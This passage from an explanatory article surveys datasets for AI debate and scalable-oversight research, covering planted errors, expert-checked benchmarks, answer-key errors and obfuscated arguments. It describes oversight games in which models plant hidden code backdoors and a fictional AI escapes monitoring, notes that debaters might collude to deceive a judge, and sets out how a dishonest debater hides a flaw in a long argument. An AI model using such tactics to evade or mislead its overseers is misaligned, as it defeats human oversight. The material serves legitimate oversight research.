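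More recent work on larger systems has not settled the matter. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) tested AI reviewers on 100 errors planted in ten psychology papers. Every system struggled with omissions, and seven of the errors were missed by all of them. The study reports that a group at the University of Chicago planted errors in papers from eight fields, and that the group's best system found 71.6% of them. It also says that its most important unknown is how planted errors relate to natural ones. The planted errors were spread evenly across categories, while real papers may contain mostly the kinds that AI reviewers miss. The study also did not count false alarms, so a reviewer that objected to every paragraph would find many planted errors without being penalized.

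A critic's score on planted errors therefore probably overestimates its score on natural ones. Experimenters who use planted errors to screen a dataset may choose a domain in which the critic has no real advantage over the judge. Natural errors are hard to locate, which is one reason some researchers pay experts to mark them, as in FindTheFlaws.

### Games with a hidden truth

The rules of a game can also supply an answer key. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025), language models played four games in which a Guard represents the overseer and a Houdini tries to escape oversight.

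- In Mafia, five villagers try to identify one hidden opponent, who removes a player each night. The villagers are the Guards.
- In Backdoor Code, Houdini adds a hidden fault to a program. It must still pass the original tests but give a wrong output on an input that Houdini names, and the Guard must not flag it.
- In Wargames, a fictional AI tries to escape from a company while a monitor tries to stop it.
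- In Debate, two debaters are the Houdinis and the judge is the Guard.

The correct answers in Mafia and Backdoor Code are certain, because the game assigns the roles and software can run the faulty program. In Wargames, another model narrates the story and decides whether the AI escaped, so the outcome depends on that model's judgment. For Debate, Engels and colleagues used existing question sets, including TruthfulQA, QuALITY and PrOntoQA.

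They gave each model one rating as a Guard and one as a Houdini, on the Elo scale from chess. A Guard rated G beats a Houdini rated H with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

They then plotted these ratings against each model's general ability, measured by scores from a website where people vote on models' answers. In Debate on TruthfulQA, stronger models made better judges, while the debaters' rating stayed flat. Engels and colleagues expected the debaters' rating to stay flat because debate is adversarial, so greater skill helps both sides.

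Finally, they calculated the chance that a weak trusted model could oversee a much stronger one through a series of steps, where each model that passes inspection then oversees a slightly stronger one. Every step must succeed, so the overall chance is the product of the chances at each step. For a gap of 400 points in general ability, the best plans had a 51.7% chance of success in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames.

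Debate's lead is weak evidence that debate works. If the debaters' rating is truly flat, the first judge faces equally strong opposition however many steps the plan has, and every further step adds a chance of failure. The best plan is then a single debate, and 51.7% is the first judge's chance of getting it right, barely better than guessing between two answers. The other games have different rules and different odds for a guesser, so the four percentages are not directly comparable. Engels and colleagues also assume that the debaters oppose each other, but note that advanced systems might cooperate to deceive the judge.

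Games could supply debate questions more directly. After a round of Mafia, two debaters could argue over which of two players was secretly a mafia member, and the judge could read the players' discussion. The correct answer would be certain, but the discussion might contain too little evidence to determine it, in which case even a perfect judge could only guess. Experimenters would have to remove such rounds, and the rules of the game provide no way to identify them.

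Using a stronger model to plant errors does not guarantee subtler ones. In Backdoor Code, more capable models won more often as Houdini, but only because more of their backdoors worked. Among working backdoors, those written by stronger models were no more likely to deceive the Guard, and Engels and colleagues say that many were obvious to people.

### When the judge hardly needs a debate

Both planted errors and generated questions can contain surface cues that reveal the false side. If an altered chain of logic contains many more instances of "not" than the original, a judge can count them and ignore the arguments. Researchers can test for such cues by showing the judge the two candidate answers without the facts. Accuracy well above 50% suggests a cue. McAleese and colleagues ran a more demanding test by training models to tell tampered code from untouched code. Small models had difficulty,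 which suggests that the contractors left no trivial traces, but performance improved steadily with model size.

Even with the cues removed, PrOntoQA has a deeper problem, because checking a chain takes no judgement. To grade models, Saparov and He wrote software that translates each sentence back into logic and tests whether it follows from earlier ones. A judge who could run that software would not need debaters. A judge without it mainly struggles to keep track of a long list, and an honest debater helps mostly by pointing to the right line, much as a debater points to the right quotation when the judge cannot see the story.

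Still, the theory of debate relies on disputes that narrow to one step a weak judge can check, and PrOntoQA produces such disputes. It can show whether debaters find the decisive step and whether the judge uses it. In the failed debates that Kenton and colleagues read, the judge often did not use it.

These questions also use a narrow range of language. PrOntoQA has one rule of inference and a few sentence patterns, so a dishonest debater has no vague terms to exploit and no context to omit. *Unveiling Reasoning Thresholds in Language Models* (2025) describes an extension, PrOntoQA-OOD, that adds a complete set of deduction rules, along with proofs that combine them. Even with this extension, the debaters have only formal statements to argue about.

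The planted errors differ from natural ones even within PrOntoQA. When InstructGPT's reasoning failed, the first departure from the correct proof was usually a true and valid step that led in the wrong direction. In the example about Fae, the model might conclude that she is a mammal, which is true but does not help show whether she is herbivorous. Swapping "is" and "is not" never produces this kind of error. A critic trained on swapped chains would learn to look for false statements, and it could approve an argument in which every sentence is true but the conclusion does not follow.

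McAleese and colleagues tested short pieces of code, and they note that a bug in real work may be spread over many lines and be hard to locate or explain. An error planted in a single step has one location, so the debaters can always point to it. Elasky and colleagues leave open whether their results on code and puzzles would hold in fields where no program can check the answer, such as the design of scientific experiments.

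## Answers checked by human experts, and how they compare with generated data

Programs can't check most answers in medicine or organic chemistry, so debate experiments on these subjects need human experts. The experts may write the questions, answer one another's questions to check the answer key, or mark the step where a solution goes wrong. This takes far more time per question than running a program, and experts also make mistakes. In 2026, auditors found faults in a large share of the items they examined from two well-known datasets that experts had already reviewed.

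### How experts built GPQA

Rein, Hou and colleagues released GPQA, a set of very hard four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry, in 2023 for research on scalable oversight. A judge from another field can read a whole question and still not know the answer, so the dataset creates a skill gap without hiding anything from the judge. Five of the eight researchers who wrote GPQA also worked on the human debates about QuALITY that Michael and colleagues published the same year.

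The team took each question through four steps:

1. Someone who has a PhD in the field, or is working towards one, writes the question and four possible answers.
2. A second expert answers it and comments on it, and the writer can then revise it.
3. A third expert answers the revised version.
4. Three skilled people from outside the field try to answer it with unrestricted access to the web.

The outsiders spent an average of over 30 minutes per question and answered 34% correctly, according to the summary in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026). Guessing would have scored 25%.

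The experts chose the writer's answer 65% of the time. In *Can good benchmarks contain mistakes?*, a 2024 post for NYU, David Rein wrote that up to 35% of the questions might therefore be faulty. But experts also make mistakes on good questions. Rein's team found that in a quarter of the disagreements, the expert's own comments described making a mistake. Counting those cases as agreement raises the agreement rate to 74%.

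These percentages cover every question the team collected. Experimenters mostly use the Diamond set, 198 questions that most of the outsiders got wrong. On each, both experts chose the keyed answer, or one did and the other made a clear mistake. Rein still expects a few errors, because an expert can pick the keyed answer for a bad reason. One question about quantum computing had incorrect wording and a wrong coefficient. The first expert agreed with the writer's answer, admitted to a careless mistake, and liked the question. The second noticed the wording, but only after the single round of revision. In a debate on that question, a debater assigned to a wrong option could truthfully point out both faults.

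The dataset cost about $120,000, not including Rein's salary. Experts earned almost $100 an hour on average, and the outsiders could earn large bonuses for correct answers. Rein roughly estimates 30 minutes to write a question, 15 minutes for each expert check and 20 minutes for each outsider, which adds up to two hours per question, though the outsiders actually took longer. Spread over the Diamond set alone, the $120,000 comes to about $600 per question. Experts were also hard to recruit, since the people with the deepest knowledge usually have good jobs and little interest in extra income.

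Rein and colleagues measured the gap between people. An experimenter who uses a model as the judge has to measure it again, because current models score highly on these questions. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* results page, which the testing company has archived because the set is saturated, lists a best score of 95.45%. No more than about 5% of the answers in the Diamond key can be wrong, unless that model memorised the key or makes the same mistakes as the question writers.

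### Solutions with marked errors

If the answer key contains only final answers, an experimenter can score the judge's verdict but not the reason for it. Suppose a solution to a medical question gives the wrong diagnosis but the correct dose. A critic claims that the dose is too high, and the judge rejects the solution for that reason. The experimenter records a correct verdict, even though the critic's argument was false.

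*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) is meant to help detect such cases. Its five parts contain solutions in which experts confirmed the reasoning or described the errors. One part, CELS, covers three subjects.

| Set | Questions | Solutions and errors | Usable samples, of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial MedQA | Medical exam questions selected to be difficult | Models wrote the solutions and made the errors themselves; clinicians described them | 222 of 319 |
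| GPQA Diamond Plus | The GPQA Diamond set | One correct and one flawed step-by-step solution per question; experts wrote the flawed ones | 382 of 396 |
| Modified TheoremQA | Problems that require a known theorem | Models wrote correct and flawed step-by-step solutions | 190 of 190 |
| Python650 | Programming problems with a proposed program | Models argued for and against each program; programmers annotated the arguments | 1,266 of 1,296 |
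| CELS Law | US contract and evidence law | Models wrote four solutions per question; experts labelled every sentence | 40 of 40 |
| CELS Lojban | Lojban, an invented language based on formal logic | As for law | 120 of 192 |
| CELS Surgery | Surgery | As for law | 212 of 220 |

A sample is usable if the experts confirmed that the question and its options were unambiguous. They ruled out 30% of the medical exam samples and 38% of the Lojban ones. The law set has 522 labelled sentences across 40 solutions, but it covers only ten questions, with four solutions each.

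Recchia and colleagues asked eight models to judge whether each solution was correct and to describe any error they found. Another model then compared these descriptions with the experts'. On GPQA Diamond Plus, GPT-4o spotted flawed solutions about as well as Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, but was worse at identifying what the flaw was.

On several tasks, Llama 3.3 70B scored lowest, at least one other model scored clearly higher, and the best model or the human experts scored higher still. Recchia and colleagues recommend these tasks for sandwiching experiments, with Llama as the judge and the intermediate model as the system under oversight. The tasks include judging the Python programs and naming the errors in the Lojban and medical exam solutions.

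The models ranked differently in different subjects. Claude models were good at explaining errors in the law solutions, while GPT-4o and o3-mini did very poorly, though the margins of error were large because there were so few questions. An experimenter should therefore choose a pair of models for each subject, and choose from current models, since the ones tested date from 2024 and 2025. The dataset suits the screening procedure that Elasky and colleagues' results suggest, because the judge and the critic can classify the same labelled solutions before anyone runs a debate.

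If debate gets worse on harder questions, knowing where experts found errors can also help explain why. Judges may find the arguments harder to follow, or debaters may find that bad arguments work better. The second explanation would be more worrying, because training on the judge's verdicts would then reward dishonesty. Verdicts alone can't distinguish between these explanations. Recchia and colleagues propose comparing the flaws that debaters allege with the flaws that experts marked.

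This comparison depends on the experts' descriptions of errors, which are less reliable than labels of right and wrong. On the medical exam solutions, a single clinician named the same error as the annotators in only 34% of cases. The same clinician had an F1 of 0.55 for telling correct solutions from flawed ones, compared with 0.44 for accepting every solution and 0.94 for the best model. When the researchers gave o3, then OpenAI's strongest reasoning model, both the correct and the flawed solution to a GPQA question, it identified the same first error as the experts 79% of the time. Agreement was lowest for arguments that reached the right verdict about a Python program through faulty reasoning. A human annotator named the annotated fault in 26% of them, and the best model did so in 40%. If a debater alleges a flaw that does not match the annotation, an experimenter should read the argument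 before calling it false.

Errors in human-checked datasets can still be artificial. Experts wrote some of the flaws deliberately, and models inserted others that people then reviewed or rewrote. Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that a deceptive model, or one trained to debate, might make different kinds of error.

### How wrong keys shrink a real gain

Let a be the judge's true accuracy and e the share of questions whose key is wrong. Suppose that there are two possible answers, and that errors in the key have nothing to do with the judge's own errors. A verdict then matches the key if both are right or both are wrong, so

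measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + a(1 − 2e).

If a fraction e of the answer keys are wrong, a perfect judge scores 1 − e, and any difference between two conditions shrinks by the factor 1 − 2e. For example, if 10% of the keys are wrong, a judge whose true accuracy rises from 70% to 80% appears to improve from 66% to 74%, a gain of 8 points instead of 10.

Wrong answer keys can shrink the measured gain, so an experiment needs more questions to detect it. If wrong keys reduce a 5-point gain to 4 points, and verdicts differ on 15% of the questions, the number of paired questions needed rises from about 460 to about 730. Wrong keys don't lower the 15% because, when each question has two possible answers, one of two opposing verdicts always matches the key.

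If experimenters know the answer key's error rate, e, they can correct the measured accuracy by subtracting e and dividing the result by 1 − 2e. For the human debates about QuALITY, Michael and colleagues' estimate of the best attainable score implies that e is about 7.5%. If key errors were independent of the judges' errors, the judges' true accuracy was about 90% after debate and 78% after consultancy, a difference of about 12 points instead of the measured 10.

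Errors in the answer key shrink the measured gain less when there are more answers to choose from. With four options and errors spread evenly among them, the factor is 1 − 4e/3, so at the same 10% error rate a real gain of 10 points is measured as 8.7. Cutting a four-option question down to two for a debate therefore makes the score more sensitive to errors in the key. It can also leave both debaters defending wrong answers. If the key is wrong and the experimenter picks the other option at random from the remaining three, the debate includes the true answer only one time in three.

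Rein argues that a dataset with many mistakes can still be very useful. He suggests treating the rate of expert agreement as a ceiling and comparing models only below it. *From Small to Large* (2026), an evaluation of twelve models on medical questions, supports his argument. Removing 125 questions whose answer keys looked wrong raised every model's accuracy by two to three points and left the ranking unchanged, except that two tied models separated. But the models in a ranking may be tens of points apart, while the benefit of debate over a baseline is often only a few points. A dataset good enough to rank models may therefore be too noisy to measure that benefit.

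### Why hard questions have more wrong keys

Experimenters need questions the judge gets wrong, and the quickest way to find them is to keep the questions a model fails. This also keeps questions whose answer key is wrong. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 questions have wrong keys, and the model never gives the wrong answer listed in the key. If it answers 90% of the other 950 questions correctly, it fails 95 of them. It is also marked wrong on the 50 with wrong keys, so they make up 34% of the 145 questions kept.

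| Model's accuracy on sound questions | Apparent failures | Share with a wrong key |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 525 | 10% |
| 90% | 145 | 34% |
| 99% | about 60 | 84% |

The original error rate is 5% in every row, but when the model is more accurate, fewer of its apparent failures are genuine. If an experimenter used only the 145 questions in the middle row for two-answer debates, a real gain of 10 points would appear as about 3. In the bottom row most of the keys are wrong, so 1 − 2e is negative and a procedure that made the judge more accurate would appear to make it less accurate.

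*Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) measured this concentration in a dataset of 508 questions that models answer by writing database queries. A test suite compares each query's results with those of a reference query. Where the suite had rejected a model's answer, an AI audit looked for faults in the reference query. Experts who did not know which questions the audit had flagged then examined samples from three groups. They found faulty reference queries in 54.8% of the sampled questions the audit had flagged, 20.0% of those it had examined but not flagged, and 7.5% of those where the suite had rejected no answers.

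Weighted by group size, these rates mean that about 89 of the 508 questions (about 17.5%) had a faulty reference. Only about 40 of those had been flagged, so checking only the flagged questions would have missed more than half of the errors.

Keeping only questions on which independent experts agree tends to remove faulty ones, since two experts rarely arrive at the same wrong answer by accident. The GPQA Diamond set contains questions that experts answer correctly and most non-experts get wrong. Selecting questions that non-experts get wrong tends to collect faulty ones, but requiring experts to answer correctly removes most of them. An experimenter who selects hard questions using only a model has no expert check to remove the faulty ones.

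### What the 2026 audits found

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects, each with tests that a correct fix should pass. Three software engineers had reviewed each problem before OpenAI audited the set. The audit concentrated on the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not reliably solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each of these, and another team verified every fault they reported. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), 59.4% of the 138 had serious faults in their tests or descriptions.

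This figure applies only to problems that a strong model often failed, where faults are probably more common. If all the other problems, which nobody audited, are sound, about 82 problems are faulty, or 16% of the full set. The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the problems examined, was a test that accepted only one way of writing the fix. In one problem, the tests import a function called "get_annotation", but the problem description never mentions that name, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails.

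OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-bench Pro, then audited it too and withdrew the recommendation. An automated filter flagged 286 of its 731 public tasks as possibly faulty. Researchers supervising AI agents confirmed faults in 200 of these, or 27.4% of the whole set. Five software engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and this review found faults in 249, or 34.1% of the set. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are faulty. Some of the faults were tests so thin that an incomplete fix could pass. This was the engineers' most common label for 9.4% of the tasks, and the agents' for 4.1%. Nobody reviewed the unflagged tasks, so the true total could be higher.

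FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard problems that mathematicians write and vet, had a similar record. In May 2026, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced a full human review. By June, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) had reported errors in 42% of problems, with 135 corrected and 12 removed.

| Dataset | Items the auditors examined | Faulty items | Share of the whole dataset |
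|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 that a strong model often failed | about 82 | At least 16% |
| SWE-bench Pro, public tasks | 286 that a filter flagged | 200 or 249 | About 30% |
| FrontierMath | The whole set | 147 | 42% |

The three rates can't be used to rank the datasets by quality, because the auditors selected items differently and counted different things as faults. But the rates do suggest that experts miss many faults in very hard questions, even when three experts review each question. A reviewer may not have time to independently solve a problem that takes a specialist several hours or days, whereas a QuALITY reader can finish the story and answer the question within an hour.

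### When the honest debater contradicts the key

Errors in the answer key do more harm in a debate than in an ordinary test, because one debater is arguing for the answer that the key rejects. If that answer is right, the debater assigned to the keyed answer has to mislead the judge, and the supposedly dishonest debater is arguing for the truth. A good debate will expose the mistake and lead the judge to choose the true answer, which the experimenters will score as a failure.

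For example, suppose that 100 of 1,000 keys are wrong and that debate raises the judge's true accuracy from 50% to 80% on every kind of question. On the 900 questions with correct keys, debate adds 270 correct verdicts. On the other 100, the judge's score falls from 50 to 20. The measured gain is 240 verdicts, or 24 points, instead of 30.

The loss is larger if the key is wrong because of a popular misconception. A judge answering alone may share the misconception and match the key's wrong answer on 90 of the 100 questions. If debate corrects the judge on most of these, so that only 20 verdicts match the key, debate scores 70 lower on these questions and its overall measured gain is only 20 points.

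In a proposer-critic debate, a faulty test can reward a dishonest critic. Suppose a proposer fixes the fault in the "get_annotation" problem but names its function differently. The tests reject the program, so the key marks it as wrong. If an honest critic endorses the program and the judge accepts it, the experimenters record a false positive. If the critic invents a bug and the judge believes it, they record a true negative. In a comparable case, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* notes in its changelog that one public problem was misstated and that several models had correctly solved the problem as written.

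Experimenters can catch some of these errors by asking an expert to review the questions on which the judge contradicted the key. Reviewing only those questions could only raise the scores, because each correction would turn a recorded failure into a success. Debate would gain most if it produced more of these disagreements than the other conditions. A fairer approach is to send the expert a mixture of questions on which the verdict matched the key and questions on which it did not, without revealing which is which, and then apply every correction to all conditions.

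### Generated and human-verified data compared

| | Generated data | Human-verified data |
|---|---|---|
| Label certainty | Correct by construction if the program is right, but one bug can spoil many keys | Depends on how far experts agree, with mistakes concentrated in hard items |
| Cost | Almost nothing per question once the program works | About two hours of expert time per question for GPQA |
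| Scale | As many questions as the experiment needs | Usually hundreds; GPQA has 448 |
| Realism | Formal statements and a narrow range of language | Real subjects, with the ambiguity and technical detail that experts deal with |
| Freshness | New questions for every experiment | Models may train on published questions, and replacements cost as much as the originals |
| Located errors | Exact position of every planted error | Experts can mark natural errors but often disagree on where or what they are |
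| Control of difficulty | Adjustable in advance, for example through the number of inferences | Uncertain until people and models have tried the questions |

Generated data is better for testing a single mechanism, such as whether a judge can follow an objection to one false inference, while human-verified data is better for learning whether debate helps with questions people need answered.

Generated data's advantage in label certainty depends on what the program has to do. There is little room for error in building a chain of simple inferences, but much more in applying a written policy to a customer's case. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) examined datasets of such decisions and found errors shared by the program that generated the answers and the program that replayed them as a check. For example, if both programs implement a baggage-fee rule incorrectly in the same way,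 they will produce the same wrong fees, and the check will miss them. An expert who works out a few fees by hand from the written policy can expose the mistake.

Using models to write labels introduces errors. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) describes a set of medical calculations in which GPT-4 extracted values from patients' notes and a program computed the answers. In one case, GPT-4 apparently confused haemoglobin with albumin and extracted a physiologically impossible value. In another, the program counted part of a coma score twice. A third question required a correction that did not apply to the patient.

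### Combining the two

An experimenter can generate a large dataset and have experts check a random sample. If they find no errors in n questions, the true error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, or about 3% for 100 questions. At the rates Rein gives for GPQA, having two experts spend 15 minutes each on 100 questions would cost about $5,000. The experts should solve each question before seeing the answer key, or they may approve a plausible mistake.

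If errors are likely to cluster, it is better to have the expert check separate samples from different groups of questions, as in the study of database queries. Suppose strong models disagree with the key on 200 of 1,000 generated questions and agree on the other 800. An expert checks 100 from each group and finds 30 wrong answers in the key for the first group and two for the second. At those rates, the key has an estimated 60 wrong answers in the first group and 16 in the second, or 7.6% of the whole dataset. The experimenter can then use the formula above to correct the measured accuracies, but only roughly, because the formula assumes that errors in the key are independent of the judge's errors.

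Models can also select which questions experts review. *Fantastic Bugs* (2025) used statistical patterns in models' answers to flag suspicious questions in nine widely used datasets. In the best case, 84% of the questions it sent to experts were faulty. *From Small to Large* added an adversarial step in which one model judged each medical answer key and a second, instructed to defend the published key, reviewed every objection. After this review, 125 of the 136 objections still stood.

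No clinician has yet confirmed those 125, however, and models may share a misconception. On 94 of the questions where all twelve models disagreed with the key, at least eight gave the same answer. The two reviewing models rejected the key on 59 of these. That is a good reason to ask a doctor about those 59, but if an experimenter let the models rewrite the key, debates would measure agreement with the models. The danger is greater when the reviewing model is related to the debaters or the judge.

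People can also write the questions while models look for weaknesses. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) describes a workshop for mathematicians where contributors had to write a full solution to each question, even though neither the models nor the graders used it. In several cases, writing the solution revealed a mistake in the question. Five models then attempted each question, and many authors revised their wording after reading the replies. Later, the other contributors could examine every question and solution, a model reviewed them for errors, and the authors rechecked every question that no model had solved.

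GPQA Diamond Plus combines human-checked answers with deliberately flawed reasoning, so an experimenter knows both the right answer and which step is wrong. A program could extend such a set by changing a number or reversing an inference in each correct solution. An expert would then only need to confirm that the change makes the solution wrong and that a reader could not spot it from the wording alone. This is much quicker than writing a new question, although the errors would still be planted.

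## Questions on which the wrong side has the advantage

Most debate experiments report average accuracy on questions that were not selected to favour the dishonest debater, and this average can hide a serious weakness. Suppose dishonest debaters have a tactic that works on only one question in a hundred, but wins 70% of the time on those questions. If the judge is right on 80% of the other questions, its average accuracy is 79.5%, too small a drop for an experimenter to notice. A random sample of 128 questions would have a 28% chance of including none of the vulnerable ones.

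Assigned positions make the weakness even harder to see, because the experimenter picks the false answer, whereas a dishonest debater who was free to choose would pick the one that was easiest to defend. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their debaters defended fixed statements, so their results measure average performance and are little evidence about the worst false claim a debater could find. To test that case, experimenters need questions on which the wrong side has an advantage, such as an argument too long to check or a judge who already believes the false answer.

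### Long arguments with a hidden flaw

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports on debates between people about physics puzzles involving an iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. The puzzles had clear answers and some experts find them easy, but they confuse most people. One debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one.

The team kept changing the rules as dishonest debaters found ways around them. It introduced a fixed format of claims and objections to stop them from dodging questions, then added cross-examination because they used a word in one sense early on and in another later. In cross-examination, a debater can question a copy of the opponent saved earlier in the debate, which has no knowledge of what followed, and quote any contradiction to the judge.

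One tactic still worked after every change. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument containing a fatal error that the honest debater could not find. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem. Both debaters know the conclusion is false, so they know the argument contains an error, but neither knows where it is.

Their simplest illustration uses a number too large to factor. Suppose the question is whether a certain 600-digit number is prime, when it is really the product of two 300-digit primes. Both debaters know that it is not prime, because a quick test can show this without revealing the factors. The dishonest debater can still argue that it is:

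1. If the number were not prime, it would have a factor no larger than its square root. The dishonest debater divides that range into 1,000 intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. Exactly one of these claims is false.
2. The honest debater has to challenge one interval but does not know which. Finding the right one would be a step towards factoring the number, which nobody knows how to do in a reasonable time. A random choice is wrong 999 times in 1,000.
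3. The dishonest debater divides the challenged interval into 1,000 smaller ones and makes the same claim about each. By now the debate has almost certainly reached a part of the argument where every claim is true.
4. After about a hundred rounds, the dispute comes down to one possible factor. The judge does the division, finds a remainder and sides with the dishonest debater.

This is the prime-counting debate that Irving and colleagues used to show how debate works, except that in their version the honest debater could count the primes in each half and so knew which half to challenge.

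Barnes and Christiano didn't think this argument would defeat debate in practice. The honest debater could explain that factoring is much harder than checking a proof about primality tests, so failing to find the factor means little. They were more worried by the physics puzzles, because they could construct obfuscated arguments for every puzzle they studied and saw no obvious way to distinguish these arguments from honest ones.

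To defend a false answer, a debater can pick a related claim that would probably be true if the answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. The debater then argues both that this claim is true and that it implies the answer. The error is in the implication if the claim is true and in the claim itself if it is false, so an opponent who doesn't know whether the claim is true can only guess which step to challenge. The debater then defends the challenged step in the same way. After seven such splits, an opponent who only guesses has one chance in 128 of having chosen the faulty step every time.

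### Why the judge cannot tell

A long true argument looks much the same to the judge as an obfuscated one, which contains an error that the honest debater can't locate. The opponent can make the same objection to either: "At least one of these steps is wrong, but I don't know which." The judge can check a few steps, but every step of the true argument will pass, and so will nearly every step of the false one.

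Suppose two debaters each give a 200-step argument, and the false one contains a single error. A judge who checks ten random steps of the false argument finds the error only 5% of the time. If the judge initially thought each argument equally likely to be false, finding no error in ten steps of one argument lowers the chance that it is the false one from 50% to just under 49%. To have a 95% chance of finding the error, the judge would have to check 190 steps, and at that point the debaters could write out the whole argument for checking.

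Barnes and Christiano also drafted honest arguments for comparison. With less than half of each argument written out, there were already about 30 claims. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side on the final claims, a requirement they consider probably unreasonable. An expert can be justifiably sure of an answer through experience or intuition without being able to give an argument that a layperson could check step by step.

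The problem also weakens the theoretical case for debate. The result that debate can settle every problem in PSPACE assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano argue that if the debaters can only do polynomial-time computation, the judge can trust only conclusions in MA, the class of problems for which a single written proof can be verified by an efficient randomized checker. Debate would then have little advantage over asking for a written proof.

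The evidence from the human debates is weaker than the theoretical argument. *Debate update* gives examples of arguments but no win rates, so it does not show how often the tactic deceived a judge. The tactic was less clearly useful in free-form debates, because dishonest debaters already had easier ones, such as ambiguity and changing the subject.

### What a dataset of obfuscated arguments must record

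To study obfuscation, experimenters need two candidate answers, a flawed argument, and proof that the flaw is hard to find.

| What to record | What it allows experimenters to check |
|---|---|
| The false conclusion, and the opponent's own answer to the question | That the opponent knows the conclusion is false |
| The whole argument, claim by claim | Parts that a debate would never reach |
| The location of every flaw | Whether an objection names a real error |
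| A capable opponent's attempts to find the flaw | That the flaw is hidden from that opponent |
| A true argument of similar length and style | Whether the judge can tell the two apart |

The first entry is needed to rule out the possibility that a debate failed because nobody knew the answer. Without the last, a judge could get a perfect score by rejecting every long argument.

Experimenters should compare a model's success at finding the flaw with guessing. If an argument has 200 steps and one flaw, an opponent that names ten steps at random will include the flaw 5% of the time. If a model finds the flaw in 5 out of 100 such arguments, its true success rate could be anywhere between about 2% and 11%, so a few dozen arguments would be too few to rule out a useful skill. Experimenters also have to repeat the test with each new model, since it may easily find a flaw that an earlier model could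 not.

The dataset's builder has to know where the flaw is even though a capable debater can't find it. This is easy for arguments about the factors of large numbers, because the builder can multiply two primes and keep them as a secret answer key. But those arguments all look alike, and a judge could learn to distrust them. For subjects such as physics, experts could check every step over several days, while the debaters get only a few minutes. Alternatively, a program could insert one error into a long correct argument. Models often find planted errors more easily than natural ones, so the experimenter would have to discard every argument in which the opponent found the error. Experts would also have to confirm that the original argument contained no errors.

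The UK AI Security Institute's research agenda *Benchmark Design and Evaluation* calls for a dataset of debate questions on which a dishonest system could successfully use obfuscated arguments. In 2025, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* described ways of avoiding this problem as an area of active research. No published dataset seems to meet the institute's request. FindTheFlaws marks the location of errors, but its solutions are short, and models find many of the errors. Barnes and Christiano's published argument trees are closer in form, but they cover only a handful of puzzles.

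### Which questions prover-estimator debate can handle

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes rules under which the honest side can win without finding the flaw. One debater, the prover, answers the question and breaks the answer down into smaller claims that would together establish it. The other, the estimator, says how likely each claim is to be true and how the claims depend on each other. The prover then picks a claim whose estimated probability it thinks is wrong, says whether the estimate is too high or too low, and breaks that claim down in turn. In the last round, human judgement settles the remaining claim. The prover earns more the further off the estimator was, provided that it named the right direction. It can also earn rewards during the debate by showing that the estimator was inconsistent between rounds.

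Suppose a dishonest prover makes twelve claims, one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator says that exactly one is false and gives each an 11/12 chance of being true. The prover's answer requires all twelve claims, so these estimates are consistent with rejecting it. Whichever claim the prover picks is probably true, in which case the estimator is off by only 1/12. The prover earns very little because it can't find a claim on which the estimator is badly wrong.

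A dishonest estimator can try the same trick on a true argument. If all twelve claims are true, it can still say that exactly one is false, and again each estimate is off by only 8 points. To guarantee that an honest prover wins, Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore need an argument whose conclusion does not depend on small changes in these probabilities. They call an argument ρ-stable if, whenever each claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the probability that the conclusion changes is at most

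ρ × ε.

When a conclusion needs all twelve claims, ρ is 12. Suppose instead that the prover argues that most of twelve studies found a drug effective, and eight did. At least two of those eight must be wrong before the majority disappears. An estimator can cast doubt on the conclusion most efficiently by treating two unspecified studies of the eight as wrong. Each then has a 25% chance of being wrong, so ρ is only 4. The same calculation gives 4 for any number of studies if two thirds are favourable.

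Stability also determines how much training the method needs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate that the number of debates needed before training gives a useful signal grows roughly as ρ to the power of the number of rounds. With five rounds, that is about 1,000 debates when ρ is 4 and about 250,000 when ρ is 12.

Stability is needed only to accept true arguments. Even when an argument is unstable, an honest estimator can on average beat a dishonest prover using not much more computation than the prover uses. The computation grows exponentially with the number of claims in each round, so each round must contain few claims. The guarantee covers average rewards and doesn't ensure a correct verdict on every question.

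The method should therefore suit questions settled by many pieces of uncertain evidence together, as in much of science and law. It may reject a correct mathematical proof, where one wrong step would invalidate the conclusion, even if both debaters know the proof is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having software check mathematical claims and using debate for the rest. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) points out that the method would not be very useful if a large share of the relevant questions lacked stable arguments.

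Nobody yet knows how large that share is, and the paper contains proofs but no experiments with language models. A suitable dataset would contain four kinds of argument:

| | Many pieces of evidence, none essential | Long chain in which every step is essential |
|---|---|---|
| True conclusion | Should be accepted | May be rejected |
| False conclusion with a hidden flaw | Should be rejected | Should be rejected |

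A program could supply the left column by writing reports of imaginary studies and planting serious faults in a known number of them. Long proofs, with and without a hidden error, could supply the right column. Every claim would need a true or false label so that experimenters could check the estimator's probabilities as well as the final verdict. If judges accepted more false arguments as the arguments grew longer, the method would be failing at its main purpose. To estimate how useful the method is, experimenters would also need to sample ordinary questions and count how many have a stable argument that the prover can find.

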